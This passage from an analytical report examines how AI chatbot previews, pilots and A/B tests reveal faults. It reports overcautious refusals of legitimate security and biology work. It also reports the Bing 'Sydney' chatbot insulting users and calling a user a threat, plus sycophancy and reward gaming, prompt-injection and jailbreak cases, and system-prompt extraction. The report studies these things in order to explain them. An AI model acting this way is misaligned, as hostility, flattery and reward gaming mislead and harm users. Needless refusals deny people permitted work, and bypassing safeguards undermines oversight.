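| August 2025: the same cases | Agent with the launch safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025: automated attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026: attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
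| August 2026: the same source of attacks | Claude Opus 5 with the newest safeguards | 0% |

The two Opus 4.5 results show how much a failure rate depends on who is attacking. The automated attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time in the test that Anthropic reported when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported a rate of 16.7% for the same model against stronger attacks. The company had also changed its grading and the model's settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Anthropic had acknowledged in November that human security researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems.

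By the time of the general release, Anthropic was training its models against attacks found by its automated attackers, by outside red-teamers and by monitoring real use. Anthropic did not report how many came from real use, so it is uncertain how much the preview itself contributed.

One serious flaw outlasted the preview. On 26 December 2025, eight days after all paying customers got access, researchers at Koi Security reported that any website could send the assistant instructions as if the user had typed them. The Hacker News (2026) quotes one researcher saying that the user only had to visit a page. According to Penligent, a security company, Anthropic patched the extension on 15 January, and widespread attacks had not been publicly confirmed. The timing doesn't prove that the wider release led to the discovery, but ordinary testers could have used the extension for months without noticing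 the flaw, because someone had to go looking for it.

The product also changed. At the general release, Claude became able to act without the user approving each step, with a classifier checking its actions instead. Early users approved actions by hand, so their experience can't show how often the classifier will let a harmful action through.

### Previews for vetted organisations

Some previews admit no ordinary users. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, most of which build or maintain important software. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) described it as a general-purpose model that Anthropic restricted because of its ability to find security flaws. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

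Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. These faults were in the partners' software, not in the model. They are evidence of what the model can do, and so of what an attacker could do with it, but they reveal little about how it would treat a student or someone with a worrying medical symptom.

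The partners did learn something about the model's own behaviour. Cloudflare noted that Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of generally available models but still refused some legitimate security work. The refusals were inconsistent. In one example, the model declined to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed to do the same research on the same code after an unrelated change. A security team is well placed to notice this because it makes many similar requests and knows which are legitimate.

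Ordinary users got a different product. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor with similar abilities, to the public, with new classifiers that passed many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The company warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and estimated that they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. By 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. In August the company changed the biology safeguards, which in its tests cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists lab results, symptoms and biology lessons among the subjects where users should notice the difference.

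The Mythos partners could hardly have revealed this problem, because they were using the model for security work and their version didn't have the new classifiers. Anthropic had chosen to make the safeguards strict and expected complaints. But a preview of the public version among patients and students would have given it a better idea of how often the safeguards interfered with everyday questions.

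Another restriction in Fable 5 shows that a problem can be rare overall but common for a small group. Anthropic limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, without telling users when the limits applied. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). AI developers objected within days, and the company apologised and made the limits visible. If those developers send 0.1% of all messages, the limits could affect about 30% of theirs.

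The public release also brought new scrutiny of the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of them, and on 12 June the US government responded to their report with export controls. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, three days after launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor because several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests from programmers doing routine work than before.

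Little has been published about what other previews in 2026 found. Some business customers tried Fable 5 before its release, and the selection of their feedback that Anthropic published is mostly praise. The payments company Stripe, for example, reported that the model had done more than two months of a team's work in a day. Anthropic also previewed Cowork, an agent for office work, among Max subscribers from 12 January, extended it to a cheaper plan four days later and released it generally on 9 April. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list new features at each stage, but no faults that the early users found. Outsiders cannot tell from such records whether a preview revealed problems or only built up demand.

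### When a skewed group is better than a random one

A preview group can be useful without being representative. If the developer wants to find faults rather than estimate how common they are, people who look for faults can be far more effective than a random sample.

In the earlier example, a failure occurs in one of every 10 million ordinary messages, and users report it once in 1,000 times. A test with 30 million messages from random users had only a 0.3% chance of producing a report. Suppose instead that 1,000 skilled testers send 200 messages each, provoke the failure once in every 100,000 messages, and report it half the time. Their 200,000 messages would produce one report on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. The testers would be about 200 times as likely to alert the developer, with less than a hundredth as many messages.

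The cases support this argument up to a point. Snap learned about misuse from subscribers who tried to trick My AI, and professional attackers broke through browser safeguards that had stopped nearly all of an automated system's attacks. But the advantage depends on what the testers are looking for. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults. In more than 1,000 hours, the participants found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They were trying to get past the safeguards, so they had no reason to check whether the model would answer ordinary requests, such as explaining a blood test.

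Google's red-teamers also didn't prevent the answers about rocks and glue. Google didn't publish what they were looking for. If they focused on harmful or obscene content, as red-teamers often do, that would fit both the low rate of policy violations and the number of absurd answers that got through.

Skilled testers also need access to the version that the public will get, and they need to be able to create the conditions in which the fault occurs. An adult can pose as a 13-year-old for an afternoon, as the My AI test showed. Imitating someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for two months is much harder, and so is writing convincingly in a language the tester barely speaks. A group of security experts may be worse than a random sample at finding such faults, because none of the experts would run into them. The developer has to recruit people from the missing groups or wait until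 they start using the product.

Finding a fault through deliberate testing doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it. But once testers have found it, the developer knows what to look for and can estimate its rate by searching a random sample of ordinary conversations.

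## Microsoft's chatbot in India and the Bing preview

An ordinary user can find a serious fault and still fail to reach anyone who can fix it. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India posting as Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot that the company was piloting regionally in its search engine, Bing, under the code name Sydney. Gupta wrote that Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply from the thread, in which Sydney called itself "perfect and superior" and rejected any feedback.

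A Microsoft support agent replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it concerned Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai) describes another complaint, dated 5 December, that the chatbot had insisted Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user pointed out that Elon Musk now owned the company, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation.

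The exchange with Gupta is known only from one person's account. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not authenticate it, and Microsoft did not comment on it. The best reason to believe it is that it dates from November 2022, when the public did not yet know about the behaviour that made headlines in February 2023, so a hoaxer would have had little to imitate.

On 7 February 2023, 76 days after Gupta's post, Microsoft announced a new Bing with a chatbot built on a more advanced OpenAI model and opened a limited preview to people who joined a waiting list. Gupta's post became widely known only on 20 February, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to it on Mastodon. By then preview users had run into the same kind of behaviour, and Microsoft had already restricted the chatbot.

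### Ten days in public

Within a week, the Bing preview had testers in 169 countries, and within about two weeks more than a million people had access, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. Microsoft's report on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, was mostly positive and said that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up (Bloomberg gave the figure as 77%).

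An approval rate like this is a poor measure of rare hostility. If one conversation in 100 turned nasty, and every user in those conversations gave a thumbs down instead of a thumbs up, approval would fall by one percentage point, assuming one rating per conversation. The rating also measured the quality of search answers, while the trouble came mainly from open-ended chat.

Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested two causes. Very long sessions might confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the person it was talking to. The company thought most users would never see the problem, because it took a lot of prompting.

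Some users of the Bing preview quickly saw the chatbot misbehave, according to *Sydney (Microsoft)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. On 8 February Kevin Liu announced that he had tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions, and Marvin von Hagen repeated the attack the next day and posted the result on Twitter. Five days later von Hagen asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his post and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". Another user reported that the chatbot became very hostile when it looked up articles about the leaked instructions, which the news site Ars Technica independently confirmed. On 16 February the New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for the columnist Kevin Roose and insisted that his marriage was unhappy.

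Microsoft's staff could have found the failure Roose found earlier, since it took only time and some probing questions. Von Hagen's exchange depended on web pages about the chatbot's leaked instructions, and those pages existed only because the preview had attracted attention. A quiet pilot in India, however large, would not have revealed that failure unless somebody had leaked the instructions there too.

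About ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at five questions per session and 50 a day, which ruled out the long sessions it had blamed. The chatbot also began to refuse questions about its feelings. These measures were crude, and some users complained that the chatbot had become useless. Warren reports in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* that the company soon loosened the caps to six questions per session and 60 a day. By June the limits were 30 and 300.

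Microsoft kept admitting people while it worked on the problem. On 22 February it extended the preview to phones and to its calling service, Skype. In mid-March, Fortune (2023) reported that new users still had to join the waiting list but hardly had to wait. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thought Microsoft had released the chatbot irresponsibly, given how many people would interact with it (quoted in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*). Still, Microsoft had introduced the session caps about a month before access became almost unrestricted, so later users had a more limited chatbot than Roose did.

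### Why the complaints from India had so little effect

The pilot produced a warning earlier than the preview did, if Gupta's post counts as the first usable sign. The post appeared 16 weeks before the waiting list all but disappeared, while the alarming reports from the preview came only about four weeks before. But nothing Microsoft did in public between November and February suggests that the earlier sign changed its plans. Warren's sources said the company even moved its announcement of the new Bing up by a couple of weeks, from late February, to counter Google's rival chatbot, Bard.

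Scale explains part of the difference, because a million people hold more long conversations than a small pilot group. Microsoft's statements about the pilot did not include the number of users, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from a handful of complaints, especially since users don't report every failure.

Other people could also check what preview users reported. Von Hagen reproduced the attack within a day of Liu's announcement, and journalists with access could try the chatbot themselves. Gupta's readers could check the complaint only if they were in the pilot. The support agent might have passed it on, but apparently didn't know what Gupta was talking about.

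Publicity also made the fault harder to ignore. Gupta posted his complaint on a support forum, but Roose's conversation appeared on the front page of the New York Times. The preview brought more users, easier checking and greater embarrassment all at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much each contributed. A pilot with only a few thousand users might have worked if someone at Microsoft had been reading their conversations.

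Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, seems not to have known about the complaints. On 19 February, the day before the old post resurfaced, he wrote that Sydney had been running "in several markets for a year with no one complaining" and that there had been no negative feedback of this type. Matsakis reports that he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

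The year of testing would have been weak evidence about the new chatbot even if nobody had complained. Warren's sources said that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022. If so, most of that year's use involved a milder chatbot. Only use in the weeks after the change would be evidence about the behaviour that caused alarm, and Gupta complained during or soon after those weeks.

### Had Microsoft learned its lesson or ignored it?

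Microsoft's spokespeople said that insights from the earlier tests had helped inform its work on the new Bing. Bloomberg reported that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive or disturbing replies, some dating back to November. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said that researchers, policy experts and engineers studied the potential harms before the launch.

Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, defended the public preview more directly, saying after Roose's conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". His claim was too strong for that conversation, since a patient tester could have talked to the chatbot for two hours. It was truer of von Hagen's exchange, which a lab could have reproduced only by inventing web pages about the chatbot and letting it find them. The pilot, though, already involved real users outside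 the lab. If Gupta's account is accurate, they had found hostile replies months earlier, as one would expect from Scott's argument.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus drew a harsher conclusion from the same post. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, he compared Microsoft's public commitments to responsible AI with the complaints on its website, and suggested that the company had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and had "powered through". International Business Times UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* described a separate warning from OpenAI, Microsoft's supplier. If that report is right, Microsoft had reason to expect trouble even if nobody there had read the forum.

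The two accounts partly conflict. If engineers had spent months fixing the replies that users complained about in November, someone at Microsoft knew about this kind of behaviour, and Parakhin was wrong to say there had been no such feedback. But the engineers may have found similar behaviour in their own tests without seeing the forum. Microsoft did not publish what they found or changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tuning failed, targeted other faults, or somewhat improved a chatbot that had been even worse.

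Marcus's evidence shows that Microsoft had access to the information, but not that anyone who decided on the launch had seen it. Parakhin's admission suggests neglect rather than concealment. Neglect would still count against the pilot, which was meant to bring such information to the people responsible.

### Which model was running?

Both accounts depend on whether the chatbot that insulted Gupta used the same model that Microsoft launched. The name Sydney referred to a chat feature, and Microsoft could change the model behind it, so the name does not show whether the models were the same.

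The company's statements in February 2023 left open which model was answering users in November 2022. A spokesperson told The Verge that Sydney was a feature "based on earlier models", which Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. The company told Bloomberg and others only that testing had begun "more than a year ago". Parakhin spoke of several markets and a year. These statements about timing are compatible, since a test that began in 2020 had also been running for more than a year. Outsiders were also unsure where the testing took place. Schmidt thought that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in Indonesia as well as India. Digital Trends relayed an account that put the test between November and January.

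Warren's account suggests that the model changed. OpenAI shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. Microsoft combined it with Bing's search index to make a system called Prometheus, which it tested over the following months. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been using GPT-4, which OpenAI had just announced.

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that excerpt, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety committee it ran jointly with OpenAI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not told his company's board about the test.

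The New Yorker returned to the episode in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor covered it on 6 April 2026 in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*. In a passage that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an OpenAI employee takes board member Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asks whether she knows about "the breach" in India. The passage refers to "an early version of ChatGPT", which is less specific than GPT-4.

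In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers had called her. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she said Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before the joint safety board had evaluated it.

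*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved in the Indian tests, and that the company later confirmed it was. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker's investigation. But its account is second-hand and gives no date for either statement, so the timing of the reversal is less certain than the reversal itself.

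An early GPT-4 therefore ran in India before the preview. Whether it wrote the replies to Gupta is still an inference. The date fits, and so does the change in Sydney's personality that Warren's sources put in late 2022. The style of the replies fits too. The December argument about Twitter, for example, has a close parallel in the preview, where the chatbot gave a user the wrong release date for a film and then tried to convince the user that it was still 2022. However, none of the reports identifies the model behind a particular conversation, and Microsoft could have been running more than one. The answer affects each side's case differently:

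| Model behind the November replies | Microsoft's claim that the pilot informed the launch | The critics' claim that Microsoft had a warning |
|---|---|---|
| An older model | Lessons about its behaviour might not carry over to GPT-4 | Weaker, because the new model might not have shared the fault |
| An early GPT-4 | The lessons were directly relevant, but the fault survived | Stronger, because the complaint concerned a close relative of the launched model |

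The second row is more likely, and it supports the critics. It also means that the pilot partly worked as a staged rollout should, because it exposed a near-final model to real users, some of whom reported a serious fault more than two months before the preview. However, Microsoft may have changed the training, the hidden instructions or the search component in between, so the complaint did not prove that the launch version would behave the same way. A careful developer would have treated it as a reason to test that version in long, argumentative conversations.

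### A pilot before the safety review

The joint body in the dispute was the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in its October 2023 response to the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft said they had used this process for GPT-4.

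That statement and Campbell's testimony can both be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test but before the general launch. The disagreement would then be over whether a small pilot counts as a release. On a plain reading it does, since its participants were real users. If small trials were exempt, a developer could expose the public to any unreviewed model as long as it started with few enough people.

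According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker's findings, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

Campbell testified that the model posed no huge risk, but that the companies needed to set strong precedents because later models would be more powerful. The objection is therefore more about the reliability of the process than about any harm done in India. A review might have missed the hostility, especially if it focused on dangerous capabilities. But it would have let the reviewers ask who would monitor the pilot and where complaints would go, and the support agent's reply suggests that Microsoft had not settled the second question.

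### What Indian users knew

People in the February preview had asked to join it, knew they were testing an unfinished product, and could read Microsoft's requests for feedback. Users in India had much less information. Warren found that the 2021 version of the interface had a notice describing the chatbot as "an experimental AI-powered Chat on Bing.com". Madhyamam says Indian users tried GPT-4 without knowing it.

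Both can be right. The notice told people they were using an experimental AI system, and Gupta evidently understood this, since the complaint's title called it an AI chatbot. The notice did not say which model was answering, and in 2021 it could not have mentioned GPT-4. Warren does not say whether the notice was still there in November 2022. Users also had no way of knowing that the model had not been through its safety review. Even a member of OpenAI's board learned this from a chance conversation.

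Internet companies constantly test changes on users without asking their permission, and few people would expect a consent form for a new layout of search results. Companies have more reason to ask, or at least to explain clearly, when they test a chatbot that may insult or manipulate people. Users who distrust the chatbot can close the window, but they can't weigh a risk they haven't been told about. Matsakis criticised Microsoft on similar grounds, because it had not at first disclosed the Indian test or what it learned there.

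Secrecy has some value for a test because people who don't know they have a new model will use it normally, and an unannounced pilot attracts fewer pranksters like those who overwhelmed Tay. But Microsoft could have kept the model's name secret and still told users it was testing a new version, warned them that it might become hostile, and put a button for reporting bad replies beside every answer. Gupta had asked the chatbot how to complain, and then had to find a public forum.

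## What an A/B test of a chatbot can detect

Microsoft's pilot in India had no control group, so even reading every complaint could not have shown whether the new version insulted people more often than the old one. An A/B test can detect such a difference if the developer measures insults.

### From random assignment to a decision

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta tested its chatbot characters, the AI personas that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta randomly assigned eligible users to the new model or the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. Randomising users rather than messages prevents a conversation from switching between versions halfway through. The sample size is then the number of users, regardless of how many messages they send.

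The developer also chooses a main metric, which defines success. Meta used two. Breadth is the share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the amount of activity per user, counting only people who were active at all. For each metric, the result is the lift:

lift (%) = 100 × (average in the test group / average in the control group − 1)

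Depth can mislead on its own. If 100 people send 50 messages each, and a new version attracts 10 more who send one each, depth falls by 9% although nobody is chatting less. Breadth would rise, so it helps to read the two together.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new models for seven days each. Seven beat the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The live test was most useful for the eighth. A reward model, software trained to predict which replies people prefer, had scored the eighth model's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, when 50 to 65% was normal. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably.

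Most developers also want to know whether a successful change has damaged something else, so they use guardrail metrics, which can stop a release even when the main metric improves. Crashes and slow responses are common choices, and a chatbot's guardrails could include harmful answers. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives a decision rule under which developers release a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. "Non-inferior" means that the data rule out a worsening larger than a margin the developer chose in advance.

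The non-inferiority rule is stricter than checking that no guardrail has significantly worsened. In a tiny test, a version would nearly always pass that check because the test could not detect a worsening, whereas the non-inferiority rule would block the release. The rule also makes good versions fail more often. If each of five independent guardrail tests has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless version, the version clears all five only 33% of the time. Developers who add guardrails therefore need larger tests.

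Testers also have to decide how long to run the test, preferably before it starts. If they check the result every day and stop as soon as it looks significant, they will too often mistake chance for a real difference. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that typical experiments last between three days and three months. It also cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

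Short tests also over-represent heavy users. Someone who opens the chatbot once a month, on a random day, has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a seven-day test.

### How many users the test needs

For a metric that is a share of users, such as the percentage who approve of the answers, the usual rule for the number of users in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. The rule assumes a 5% significance level, so if the versions are equally good, one test in 20 will wrongly show a difference. It also assumes 80% power, which means that four tests in five will detect a true difference of d. The difference between two measured shares has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), and d must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d²,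 and the rule rounds 2 × 2.8², which is 15.7, to 16.

Suppose that 50% of users approve of a chatbot, and the developer wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. Each group needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.005², or 160,000 users.

Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week, and a new version raises the share to 0.105%. With the average of the two rates as p, each group needs about 115,000 users. This is fewer than for the approval rating, even though crises are rare, because the increase is large relative to the starting rate. About 80 people in the control group and 121 in the test group would show signs of a crisis. If the version raised the rate by a twentieth instead of a half, each group would need about 9.4 million users.

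On a service with 100 million weekly users, a 1% test group has a million people, so the developer could easily detect the larger increase, but only if it had decided to measure it. At full scale, that increase would mean 35,000 more people in crisis each week.

No one can read a million people's conversations, so the developer would need a classifier to flag signs of a crisis, and classifiers make mistakes. If the true rate is p, and the classifier catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, the measured rate is sp + f(1 − p). A true difference of d between the groups then shrinks to (s − f)d, and false alarms add noise to the measurement.

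| Classifier | Measured rate, old version | Measured rate, new version | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.070% | 0.105% | 115,000 |
| Catches 80%, no false alarms | 0.056% | 0.084% | 143,000 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 0.156% | 0.184% | 347,000 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.055% | 1.083% | 2.2 million |

Missing a fifth of the real cases has little effect on how large the test must be. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a test about 19 times as large, because only one flagged user in 19 is really in crisis.

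These figures assume that the classifier has the same error rates for both versions, which may not be true if it reads the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. Suppose it detects a crisis partly from the helpline number in the old version's reply, and the new version agrees with the user instead of giving the number. If the classifier then catches only 53% of cases in the test group, down from 80%, the measured rates will be the same in both groups and the test will not show the increase. A larger test would not fix this. Having the classifier read only what users write would be safer, although a new version could change what they write too.

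### "Users preferred it, so it is better"

Suppose the test is large enough and the result is clear: people rated the new version more highly and used it more. The conclusion that it is better for them depends on five assumptions:

1. People give higher ratings to answers that do them more good.
2. What they like in the first week, they will still like later.
3. The average reaction is a fair guide to how vulnerable users are doing.
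4. One person's version of the chatbot does not affect anyone else.
5. People come back because the chatbot is valuable to them.

For many products, usage metrics are a reasonable measure of quality. If a map app gives better directions, drivers notice that they arrive sooner and keep using it. But people who ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel may never find out whether the advice was good.

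*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments that tested whether ratings track benefit, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disagreed with what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

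Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher. But those replies left them 25 to 62% more convinced that they were right, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the live conversations, where willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

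The imagined conflicts provide stronger evidence that people prefer worse advice, because the researchers had an independent verdict on who was wrong in those cases. In the real conflicts, some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The comparison replies also criticised the user, so criticism rather than flattery may explain part of the gap. Still, the ratings plainly gave no sign of the change in people's judgment.

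Ratings also have cruder flaws. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying thank you or good night, and seldom reward a useful clarifying question. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained heavily to attract "Love" reactions received 28% more of them in a live A/B test, but also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Perhaps people react most warmly at the end of a conversation, and the model learned to exploit this.

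When a question has a right answer, developers can check for sycophancy without relying on ratings. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes asking a model each question twice, once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". If the model is right without the belief and wrong with it, the belief caused the error. This method doesn't work for questions without a right answer, such as whether to forgive a sister.

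Users may enjoy a change because it is new and then tire of it (a novelty effect), or they may need time to get used to a change they will later prefer (a primacy effect). *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on Microsoft's experiments, warns that either can lead to the wrong decision if the lasting effect differs from the one measured in the test.

In ordinary online products, an effect usually keeps the same direction over time. Sigerson and colleagues report that Netflix compared results at two weeks and two months in 200 A/B tests, and would have made the same decision 95% of the time. Netflix's paper, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), argues that short tests are worth their occasional errors because a company can run more of them. That argument is reasonable when an error loses the company some subscribers, but weaker when it may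 harm someone's health.

The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list are also relevant to chatbots, because several involve the quality of content. When Facebook removed some quality measures, including its penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users, those users were more active by most metrics after one month but less active after two years. YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months. People may also enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI admitted after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

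In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", that is, inclined to express emotions, talk about itself and show interest in the user. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A one-week A/B test would have measured the advantage near its peak.

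At that pace the gap would have closed after about 12 more sessions, but the experiment ended before then. The effect of sycophancy may also fade more slowly than that of friendliness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, or used no chatbot. Participants felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew over time.

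This experiment also avoids a weakness of Cheng and colleagues' work, because its neutral chatbot neither endorsed nor criticised the user. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, so the difference was in how they felt about their social lives.

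The difference in satisfaction is small, about 0.20 standard deviations, but a developer could test for it. For an average score, the variance replaces p(1 − p) in the sample-size rule, which gives 16 / 0.20², or 400 people per group. The versions before and after a real update probably differ less than the chatbots in the experiment did. An effect a tenth as large would require 40,000 people per group to answer a survey three weeks later, which a large company could still manage.

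An average hardly changes when a problem affects very few people, as with the thumbs-up rate for the Bing preview. It may even rise, because vulnerable people may like the answers that harm them.

For mild effects, the average may be a fair guide to how individuals respond. Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not find larger effects among people with weaker social ties. But researchers can learn little about psychosis or suicide from experiments in which one or two thousand volunteers discuss everyday problems.

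Even in a general population, averages can hide differences in how people change over time. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder when conversations ended, which they treated as a possible sign of dependency. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimated one additional case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics instead of politics. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis, but an A/B test that compares only average ratings would miss it.

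The version of a chatbot that one user gets can affect other people, although the statistical analysis of an A/B test normally assumes that it does not. For example, if the chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, that affects the person who would have received the apology. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

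When a user's conversations with a chatbot harm someone else, such as a partner or sister, a test on 1% of users will almost always miss the harm because that person is outside the test group. If the person is in the control group, the harm makes the old version look worse and shrinks the measured difference between the versions. Developers could randomise whole households or towns, so that fewer people in close contact are given different versions. They would then need more users, because members of a household resemble one another, and they would still have to ask the partner or sister how things had turned out.

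Return visits are at least better evidence of a chatbot's value than the number of messages. When Bing deliberately gave people worse search results, users worked harder at rewording their queries, so more activity was a sign of a worse product. According to Sigerson and colleagues, those users gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The fault eventually showed up in return visits because people wanted answers and could tell that they weren't getting them.

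A chatbot that offers company or approval can make people want more of it without helping them. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100, but a month of use did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. Participants also did not find these versions more helpful.

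Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly with all three of their chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they would like to continue with. In all, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Being understood is worth something, and adults are entitled to choose a chatbot for its company, but their return to it doesn't prove that its advice is good.

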